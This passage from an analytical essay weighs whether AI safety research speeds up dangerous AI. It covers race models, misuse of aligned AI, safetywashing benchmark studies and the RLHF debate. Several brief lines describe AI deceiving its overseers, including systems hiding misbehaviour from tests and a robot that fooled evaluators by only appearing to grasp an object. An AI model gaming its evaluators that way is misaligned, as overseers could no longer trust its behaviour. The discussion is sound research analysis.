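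### A race in which better safety raises the risk

Safety knowledge can raise risk even if every competitor receives and uses it. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each round. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or (from level 2) deploy a less capable version that it understands better. The more capable version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state at level 3 can use the technology without risk, which gives states at lower levels a reason to wait.

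Each state's loss from a disaster is 1. If there is no disaster, the winner's loss is 0 and the loser's is *e*, which lies between 0 and 1. In the paper, *e* is called "enmity" and measures how badly each state wants to avoid losing.

In the paper's low-enmity example, *e* is 0.3, and one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The less capable version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. The table shows what happens as the most capable version becomes safer. The final column follows from the model's rules and the example's other settings, assuming the states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour.

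| Chance of disaster per use of the most capable version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both use the less capable version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the less capable version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use the most capable version | 9% |
| 16% | Both use the most capable version they can build | 17% |
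| 6% | Both use the most capable version they can build | 6% |

People take more risks when an activity becomes safer, an effect called risk compensation. Because of this effect, a safety advance that lowers the risk per use from 22 to 16 percent more than quadruples the overall chance of disaster. Even an advance that lowers it to 6 percent leaves the world worse off than before.

In this model, shared safety knowledge raises risk under two conditions. First, the states must be holding back from the most capable version because it is too dangerous. Second, the new knowledge must make that version safe enough to tempt them to use it, but not safe enough to offset the extra risk they take by doing so. If they are already using that version, making it safer reduces the risk. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using it already, so safety research is more clearly beneficial between them than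 between states that can tolerate losing to each other.

Stafford and colleagues give fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major military powers had held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and partial safety improvements might persuade governments to go ahead while substantial risks remained. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until they can greatly reduce the risk, or work on the safety of a less powerful alternative.

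Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe developed with two other researchers. In that model, risk compensation can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but a net rise in risk needs restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". One likely reason for the difference is that states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* choose between only a few versions, so a small safety improvement can tip them into a much riskier choice. If developers can adjust their risks gradually, a small improvement should produce a smaller response. Competition therefore seems more likely to use up part of a safety gain than to reverse the gain.

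In another model, from *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that a leader can sometimes reduce the danger by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a risky technology. But the leader may refuse if it expects the knowledge to strengthen its rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists strengthening a rival among the risks of cooperation, along with the possibility that a shared safety advance makes a harmful system more suitable for deployment.

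### Alignment in the wrong hands

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment research faces a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, but an aligned AGI would do what some group of people wanted, and that group might use it to take control from everybody else. Misuse on that scale needs a system that reliably follows orders and carries out long plans, and alignment is supposed to provide that reliability.

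Developers could in principle escape the dilemma by aligning a system with the interests of everyone it affects, or by aligning it well enough to prevent a takeover but not well enough for anyone to use it for a long and complicated plot. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current techniques make misuse easier, because they work for almost any goal. RLHF trains a model towards whatever its raters prefer. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, can make the model more honest or less honest. Users can trick a model into ignoring its training, and its designers can retrain it for a new purpose, often cheaply.

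Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI follow instructions, so a malicious user might get a controllable system without help from safety researchers. The paper does not estimate how much difference safety researchers make, which is the hardest part of its argument to establish. Its evidence on biological weapons is also mixed. Two 2024 studies found that access to a language model did not significantly improve people's attack plans, while company reports from 2025 suggested that newer models were becoming more useful for such work. The paper calls its conclusion plausible but "necessarily speculative".

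Smaller-scale misuse is better documented. Ball and Hackemann report in *Position* that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". Companies must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. After Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model Grok, its answers moved towards his political views.

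These cases show that people use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation, but not that alignment research contributed much to either. The changes to Grok apparently came from its system prompt, hidden instructions that a developer can rewrite in minutes. Yi-large probably had a filter that checked answers after the model wrote them. Neither method needs advanced research. Training a model to refuse thousands of political questions draws more on alignment research, though a government can also censor AI by banning foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. A ban is cruder, because alignment lets a government keep a useful model and remove only the answers it dislikes.

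The two papers also show that a remedy for one kind of misuse can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when users try to trick it. This would help stop a terrorist from getting weapons advice, but it would also help a censor, because where a model is censored, the same tricks may be the only way to get a truthful answer from it. *Position* describes a libertarian view of these tricks as "freedom insurance". Whether robustness reduces misuse therefore depends on whether the developer or the user is the greater danger. Rules such as independent risk assessments and legal liability for AI harms have less of this drawback, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect them to reduce both misuse and the risk of an AI takeover.

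### Nielsen's argument against alignment as the main goal

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a broader case that includes both misuse and speed. It concerns "recipes for ruin", which are cheap, easily made technologies that could kill most or all of humanity. An engineered virus might be one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- If such recipes exist, superintelligent AI will make them much easier to find and use.
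- Aligning some systems will not prevent this, because other people will build systems without the same restrictions or remove the restrictions from existing ones.
- Alignment makes advanced AI acceptable to customers, governments and the media, so companies develop it sooner.
- The laws, institutions and physical defences that could protect people do not improve any faster as a result.
- Much alignment work therefore hastens the danger and leaves the world as vulnerable as before.

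Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues to show how easily restrictions can be removed. For a few hundred dollars, they retrained an openly available model so that it gave far more help with obtaining pandemic viruses. Nielsen also compares AI safety with fire safety. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire, and a safer match could not have replaced that protection. On this view, safety depends on the surroundings as well as the system. His example of safety work speeding up AI development is RLHF, which made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience and so helped start a race to build more powerful AI.

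Many readers took him to mean that nobody should align AI. He replied that alignment is probably necessary but is only a means to safety. AI companies will pay for alignment because it improves their products, but nobody has a comparable commercial reason to pay for better institutions. He therefore advises people to work on what the market underfunds, such as governance, a pause in AI development or defensive technology.

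But if companies would supply alignment anyway, an additional alignment researcher does little to improve safety or speed AI up, and the work is mostly a waste of talent. It raises risk on net only if it provides something that companies would not soon have found themselves. Nielsen's point about the market is too weak to support his claim that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. The claim might still be true of a few people who were years ahead of everyone else, or of the field as a whole, but it is harder to defend for the typical new recruit.

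Companies also have little reason to pay for alignment work that does not help sell current products. Theoretical work on systems that do not yet exist may therefore be as neglected as governance. If so, his own advice to avoid what the market wants would be a reason to do it.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, argued that if one AI system is going to end up in control of the world, almost everything depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen answered that plenty of alignment work would still get done, and that this work had probably brought such a system closer while making it less likely that a single system would end up in control. He admitted that the issue is "genuinely very complicated". A related reply is that better institutions only delay the danger, while an aligned superintelligence might provide lasting protection, for instance by refusing to develop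 technologies that society cannot yet handle. That works only if nobody can build a rival system willing to develop them, so Nielsen's point about restrictions that other people can remove applies here too.

Nielsen's alternative, working on institutions and defences, does not avoid the problem entirely. People who do this work will increasingly need AI, and he worries that paying for it strengthens the same companies.

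### AI assistants for safety research

Many alignment researchers hope that AI systems will eventually do much of their work. An assistant that can write code, run experiments and analyse the results for a safety team can do the same for a team trying to make models more capable. If it helps capabilities research more than safety research, safety falls further behind.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, gives a reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Capabilities are easier to measure than safety, partly because a system may hide its misbehaviour, and AI systems that do research will find it easier to improve what they can measure. Suppose an AI assistant triples the speed of capabilities research and doubles the speed of safety research. When AI reaches any given level of ability, people will have done only two-thirds as much safety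 work as they would have done without the assistant. If the assistant doubles the speed of both, they will have done the same amount of safety work, but legislators will have had half as long to respond.

The claim that safety research is harder to speed up than capabilities research is still mostly conjecture. Some safety tasks, such as finding security flaws, have clear measures of success, and AI might speed up certain defences more than the threats they address. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to collect evidence by testing AI on both kinds of research and by asking staff on safety and capabilities teams how much it helps them. Randomised trials that compare human and AI performance would be more informative but take much more effort. Companies should also track how researchers spend the time they save, because some of it may go to capabilities research.

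A safety team that only uses AI assistants adds little risk, since companies already develop products such as Codex and Claude Code for profit. The risk is greater for a team that builds something companies do not yet have. This might be an assistant that is good at judging which experiments are worth running, a skill that would be as useful to a capabilities team as to a safety team. Chan and colleagues cite an early study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

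### What to count

Safety research has also brought people, money and attention to AI companies. People who disagree about whether it has been net positive may be counting different effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety research has directly done 100 units of good and 10 units of harm by speeding up AI. Suppose its ideas also inspired someone to found a company that did 150 units of harm by speeding up AI and 40 units of good through its own safety work. The total is +90 if we leave out the company's effects and −20 if we include them.

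Whether to count the company's effects depends on whether it would have existed without the safety research. If its founders would have started it anyway, its effects do not belong in the total. If there was an even chance that they would not have, half of its effects belong, and the total is +35. With these numbers, safety research is net negative only if that chance was more than about 82 percent.

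Anyone who counts the company's harm also has to count its benefits. Safety researchers inside a company may notice warning signs sooner, and Redwood Research points out that valuable employees can win safer policies by threatening to quit. Similarly, public attention attracts regulators as well as investors.

Which effects to count also depends on the decision being made. A historian who asks whether the whole field has been net positive should include the companies it helped to create. A researcher deciding whether to publish a paper should leave them out, because those companies will exist either way. Someone considering a job at one of them should count what their own presence would add, including their help with recruiting and any influence they might have over its policies. A funder who pays to train new safety researchers should expect some of them to take capabilities jobs later and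 count the effects of that work as a downside of the grant.

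## Measuring whether a method improves safety more than capability

Researchers can test a model with and without a method to measure whether the method makes it more capable. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers do this routinely and use a questionnaire to assess their own work. Researchers can't easily measure whether a safety paper will help to found a company or persuade a regulator.

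Under one rule, researchers first measure how much their method improves a safety score, such as a model's resistance to attacks. They then measure how much it improves general capabilities, using standard tests such as accuracy in labeling photographs or scores in Atari games. The method counts as a safety advance only if it raises safety by more than the added capability alone would have.

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it learns a particular task, shows why that last condition is needed. It improves both accuracy and several measures of robustness, so a safety team could report better robustness after doing only what capabilities researchers were already doing.

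### A worked example

Suppose researchers have tested many models and found that each extra point of capability usually comes with half a point of safety. They then try three methods on a model that scores 60 for capability and 50 for safety.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Safety expected from capability alone | Extra safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| With method 1 | 60 | 56 | 50 | +6 |
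| With method 2 | 70 | 58 | 55 | +3 |
| With method 3 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The last column comes from this calculation:

*Extra safety = change in safety − 0.5 × change in capability*

Method 3 produces the highest safety score but no extra safety, because a typical model with a capability of 80 would also score 60. Method 1 produces the lowest safety score of the three but the most extra safety. Method 2 is harder to judge because it adds three points of extra safety but also ten points of capability, which may bring dangerous AI closer.

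Hendrycks and Mazeika give no formula for their "safety-capabilities ratio", so this subtraction is only one way to apply their idea. The figure of 0.5 is uncertain because it depends on which models the researchers tested. If the true figure were 0.8, method 2 would add no extra safety (8 − 0.8 × 10 = 0), while method 1 would still add six points because it doesn't change capability. This is a practical reason to prefer Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter advice to minimize capabilities externalities.

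### Anomaly detection

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the rule with anomaly detection, which warns people when an AI system receives input unlike the data it learned from. They plotted the accuracy of image models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against how well the models detected anomalies. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as stranger than a randomly chosen normal image, which is 50 percent for a detector that guesses.

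More accurate models generally detected anomalies better, so a researcher could raise the detection score just by building a better image model. But the plot also showed that researchers could rise above the trend line by improving detection without substantially improving accuracy. They would need to do this to solve the problem, because even at perfect accuracy the trend line reaches an AUROC of only about 88 percent.

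Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections to their rule. One comes from researchers who think they need to advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already study plenty of neglected problems, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. This is a good answer as long as today's problems are similar enough to the later ones.

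Other people argue that a well-meaning organisation should race to build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any organisation could reliably keep a large lead. Even if one could, they think spending the same resources on safety might reduce risk more.

The third objection is that safety work creates a false sense of security, so companies release models earlier. The researchers reply that many companies lacked any credible safety effort at the time, but that people should watch for the problem in future. This mostly postpones the objection, and neither of the two measurements would detect the problem.

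### Turning many test scores into one

The rule works only if the safety score measures something other than capability. Researchers usually get safety scores from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, checked whether common safety benchmarks were actually measuring capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

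They studied 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They analysed the two groups separately, in five steps:

1. They made a table, or matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. These covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
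2. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 12 columns that varies most from model to model.
4. They used each model's value on this combination as its capabilities score.
5. They compared the order of the models on the capabilities score with their order on each safety benchmark.

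The capabilities score of model *i* is *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂, where each *z* is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. Among the chat models, the scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in benchmark results among chat models and 78.3 percent among base models. It is a fair but incomplete summary, because models that did well on one capability test mostly did well on the others.

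The fifth step uses Spearman's rank correlation. It is 100 percent if two rankings are identical, −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. If there are *n* models and no ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the sum of the squared differences (*d*²) is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80 percent.

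Ren and colleagues set up every safety score so that higher meant safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety. They treated any correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks used to compute the capabilities score had correlations with it between 61.5 and 89.7 percent.

### Which safety benchmarks followed capability

About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

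| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
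| Coping with deliberately confusing text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

MT-Bench uses a language model to judge answers to 80 multi-part questions. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Researchers have used both as tests of alignment, but models' rankings on them largely reflected capability. The amount of computing used to train a chat model predicted its MT-Bench ranking about as well as its capability did, with a correlation of 79.8 percent. These findings support Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier point that people prefer smarter models. But a chat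 benchmark may not include the situations in which a capable model would be dangerous, so the findings don't show that alignment is the same as capability.

The two calibration results show how much can depend on the choice of score. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always 60 percent confident, and another is right 90 percent of the time and always 90 percent confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term, which here is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones. That gives 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, and lower is better. The Brier score therefore rewards the second model for knowing more. (For calibration, the correlations in the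 table are with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, not with the capabilities score.)

Weapons knowledge shows why a higher score on one safety benchmark may not mean less risk. The correlations for chemical weapons and cyberattacks were −81.1 and −86.0 percent, similar to the one for biological weapons. A developer who trains a larger model can expect it to repeat fewer misconceptions but also to know more about weapons, and reporting only the first change makes the model look safer.

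Khoja (2024), a member of the team, concluded in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that researchers should concentrate on safety problems that larger models will not solve. On these figures, sycophancy is a better choice than common misconceptions. The advice assumes that the correlations will last, but the team's study gives a reason to doubt this. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2 percent among base models and −31.4 percent among chat models. Developers train many chat models to refuse harmful requests, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, a correlation depends on how the models were trained as well as on what the benchmark tests.

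This also makes the high correlations harder to interpret. The companies that build the most capable chat models may also do the most safety training, so capable models could score well partly because of real safety work. Base models have not had that training, and their correlations were still 64.2 percent for MT-Bench and 69.7 percent for TruthfulQA, which suggests that safety training is not the whole explanation.

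The sample was also less varied than its size suggests, because eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. Even if all 26 had been independent, the usual approximation would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 57 to 90 percent for the MT-Bench correlation. That range is high enough to show a strong link, but too wide to determine whether MT-Bench correlates with capability more closely than Chatbot Arena does.

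A rank correlation doesn't show how much scores change with capability. If the weakest model scores 90.0, the strongest scores 90.5 and the others fall in order between them, the correlation is 100 percent, even though the scores differ by at most half a point. Ren and colleagues say that a benchmark is most open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a steep slope, meaning that scores rise a lot as capability rises. However, they mostly report correlations.

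### Whether arguments could have predicted the results

Ren and colleagues set out common arguments for and against working on most of these areas and concluded that these arguments were a poor guide to the correlations. Their clearest example is robustness to attacks. Supporters of this work argue that it concerns rare, hostile cases and has little to do with general intelligence, just as being able to survive poison doesn't make a person cleverer. Critics argue that a robust model can handle unfamiliar situations, and that this ability is what intelligence is.

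The critics were right about ANLI, an older benchmark of confusing text, and the supporters were right about jailbreaks. Another older benchmark, AdvGLUE, alters questions from an ordinary language test with typing errors, rewording and other distractions. Scores on the ordinary questions had a correlation of 61.7 percent with capability, and scores on the altered questions had a correlation of 65.5 percent, so these changes did not make the test more independent of capability.

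The conclusion against verbal arguments is stronger than the evidence supports. Nobody wrote down predictions before seeing the results or counted how many arguments turned out right, and Hendrycks wrote the arguments on both sides. Some verbal arguments also matched the results. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued that training on users' preferences would add capability, and that researchers who want truthful models should work on calibration and honesty, not accuracy. Both points fit the later figures if calibration is measured by calibration error rather than the Brier score. For weapons knowledge, the team left out the usual arguments because the negative correlation was "obvious", and the measured correlation was strongly negative.

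Each of these successes came from reasoning about what a particular score would reward, not about whether a whole field sounded like safety research. The formula for the Brier score, for example, shows that accurate models will do well on it. "Robustness" covers several tests that reward different things, so an argument about robustness in general was bound to be wrong about some of them. The team's recommendation that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability is still sensible, because the check takes little effort and people often misjudge what a score rewards.

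The team also noticed that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge correlated with capability, while scores on benchmarks of how models tend to behave did not. They warned against relying on this distinction without measurements. It fits a later result from *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions. Its safety scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' ratings for general ability.

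### What happened when researchers tested more models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audits four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell which records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The team compared each model's specificity, which is the share of harmless records it labels harmless, with its MMLU score. The rank correlation was 0.85 on their first nine models but 0.16 on twenty.

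R-Judge specificity seemed to measure mostly capability in a sample of nine models, but it looks almost unrelated to capability in the full sample of twenty. Across the same twenty models, however, MMLU had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on harmless and unsafe records. Specificity and balanced accuracy were calculated from the same answers, so whether R-Judge follows capability depends on which of the two scores is used.

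R-Judge's main score, F1, has a worse problem. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also found that models that did well on R-Judge specificity seemed to do badly on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. When the team drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a sample that small can easily show a pattern that isn't there.

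On AgentHarm, an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails gets credit for safety. An incompetent model can therefore look safe, and a capability gain can look like a loss of safety. This is the reverse of safetywashing, and it means that a negative correlation with capability doesn't prove a benchmark measures good behaviour.

The audit is a reason to be cautious about any single correlation from a couple of dozen models, including those in the table above. It doesn't overturn the 2024 results, because it examined different benchmarks and its samples were no larger.

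### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026), a larger study, raised the more basic problem of whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar and four because of formatting problems, then grouped the other 48 by what each was supposed to measure, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order.

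Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly correlated with each other. Safety benchmarks often did not, and some pairs of bias benchmarks or refusal benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the benchmarks are bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated faults. But the weak correlations make the 2022 rule easy to abuse, because a researcher whose method has no effect on one bias benchmark may find another on which it appears to improve safety a lot.

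The way a benchmark scores answers also affected the rankings. In one comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks with the same format tended to produce more similar rankings than two that tested the same thing. A correlation between a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark may therefore arise partly because both use multiple-choice questions.

The study also confirms that some safety benchmarks largely measure capability. BBQ, for example, is meant to detect social bias. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then be asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.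 This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

Ren and colleagues had already found a correlation of 76.8 percent between capability and the part of BBQ in which the text provides the answer. BBQ includes that part only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result. The two studies used different methods and mostly different benchmarks, so their agreement on BBQ is better evidence than either result alone.

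Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and a model could get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark by refusing everything. The second step of the 2022 rule could miss this, because a knowledge test such as MMLU might not reveal it. Researchers who work on refusal also need to test models on harmless requests.

Even a valid benchmark score does not measure harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent covered only risks defined in advance, and 79 percent relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which ignore how serious each failure is and how often it would occur in real use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxic content, a difference of only 2.7 percentage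 points. Requests involving hate or toxic content were also nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests were gives about six times as many failures for hate and toxic content as for self-harm.

### From benchmark scores to the effect of a paper

To find out how a method affects a model's capability, researchers have to train the same model with and without the method and test both versions, as the 2022 rule requires. A correlation across models can't show the effect of one method. For example, the correlation of −66.8 percent means that the more capable models in the 2024 sample tended to be more sycophantic, but it doesn't show whether a new method for reducing sycophancy makes a model more or less capable.

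Anomaly detection scores rise with accuracy, but a researcher can still find a method that improves detection without changing accuracy. Even the Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons, because people try to improve a popular score by whatever means they can. They cite work on how well image models handle distorted pictures, where early measures corrected for general accuracy but later researchers gradually stopped using them. A high correlation between a safety score and capability is therefore a good reason to distrust a developer who announces a better score for a new and larger model, but a much weaker reason to reject a paper that held the model fixed.

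Even a careful test on one model measures only the method's effect on that model. It misses any capability gains from other people later using the paper's ideas, and any investment the method attracts by making a model easier to sell.

Benchmark points also can't be converted into days, the unit the break-even calculation uses. In the invented example, method 2 added ten points of capability. This gain may have advanced AI by months, or not at all if a competitor was about to release an equally capable model, and the test scores would be the same either way.

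## The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

People who argue about how many days closer RLHF brought dangerous AI have to rely on the method's history, guesses about money, and a few imperfect comparisons between models.

### From an essay to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. The obstacle was that a machine that learns from ratings needs far more of them than people can realistically provide. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on the problem, suggests training an "evaluator" to predict people's ratings and letting it do most of the rating.

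Christiano, Leike and colleagues got this to work for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned to give every clip a score that would explain the choices. If two clips score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

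*P* = exp(*r*₁) ÷ (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices to score the robot's behaviour. A formula converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person will prefer the first. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. The robot practised until it earned high scores, and people had to judge less than 1 percent of what it did. OpenAI later used the same formula to train InstructGPT's reward model.

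The basic approach predated the paper by Christiano and colleagues. They listed ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on learning from human ratings or rankings, and described their own contribution as scaling the approach up to modern neural networks.

Christiano recounts what happened next in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had hoped to finish a version for language models in early 2018, but a 2017 prototype was too weak to be worth scaling, and he later judged his schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and started a larger team in 2018. By 2019 the team had used human feedback to train models to summarise text and to continue it in a chosen style, and a follow-up in 2020 made the method look ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the effort that became InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory, before the company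 released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### What the researchers hoped to gain

The 2017 team was concerned that a hand-written formula for success often rewards behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it, and they linked this safety problem to fears about AI with the wrong goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a plan for building systems that do what their users intend, starting with learning a reward from people's feedback.

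Christiano did not expect RLHF to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of what a machine does, and a machine might behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. Early experiments had already shown such misjudgment on a small scale. *Learning from human preferences*, by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, describes a robot that tricked its evaluators by only appearing to grasp an object.

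Christiano wanted to build the simple version because better versions, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, depended on it. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges the winner. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Both require training on expensive human judgments, which most researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical. He also thought that researchers would learn more about the flaws of RLHF from a working system than from arguments, and that few people would take an interest in those flaws until somebody had built one.

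### Christiano's defence

By January 2023 ChatGPT was famous, and some safety researchers thought RLHF had done more harm than good. Christiano disagreed, and answered theARGUMENT that it had sped up AI by saying that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, that companies had other ways to fix obvious faults, and that they would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered more. He thought it made AI more useful without adding much to the abilities that make AI dangerous, and that avoiding it would only create an overhang, with slower progress now and faster progress later. He compared holding back such work to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public keeps resisting them.

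Critics also said that RLHF hides problems, because it trains away only the answers that look bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF, or train them with deliberately weak evaluators to produce realistic failures. He also predicted that companies without RLHF would have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes. That is plausible, but it implies that the deeper faults remain either way.

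Some commenters preferred models that only predict text. They argued that such a model at least produces the kinds of things people write, while training on ratings changes it in ways nobody understands. Christiano attributed most of these changes to imitation training rather than reinforcement learning, and said the matter would have to be settled by experiment. He took more seriously the claim that the whole approach cannot work for very capable systems, because if it were true, most of the benefits of RLHF would be illusory. But he thought the existing arguments showed that deceptive AI was plausible, not that it was 90 percent likely rather than 50 percent.

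He wrote that better RLHF does not automatically mean better alignment, and that each RLHF project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

### A few tenths of a percent

Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote responding to Habryka (whose criticism is covered below) and Nielsen. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He thought this work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

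The two figures are consistent. Four years is 1,461 days, and 0.3 percent of that is 4.4 days. If "a few tenths" means 0.2 to 0.5 percent, the range is three to seven days.

They agree only if a day of progress in 2018 equals a day of progress later. If the industry now moves three times as fast, it could have made up those 4.4 days of progress in about a day and a half, so powerful AI would arrive only that much sooner. But the estimate is too low if most of the acceleration came after 2020, when ChatGPT brought in new money.

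Christiano added that losing a week in 2018 did not do much harm, because few people were working on AI risk then. This is right if preparation follows AI progress, so that an earlier ChatGPT also brings an earlier public response. If preparation instead grows over time regardless of AI progress, the lost week comes just before dangerous AI arrives, when many more people are working on the risk.

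### Ten billion dollars

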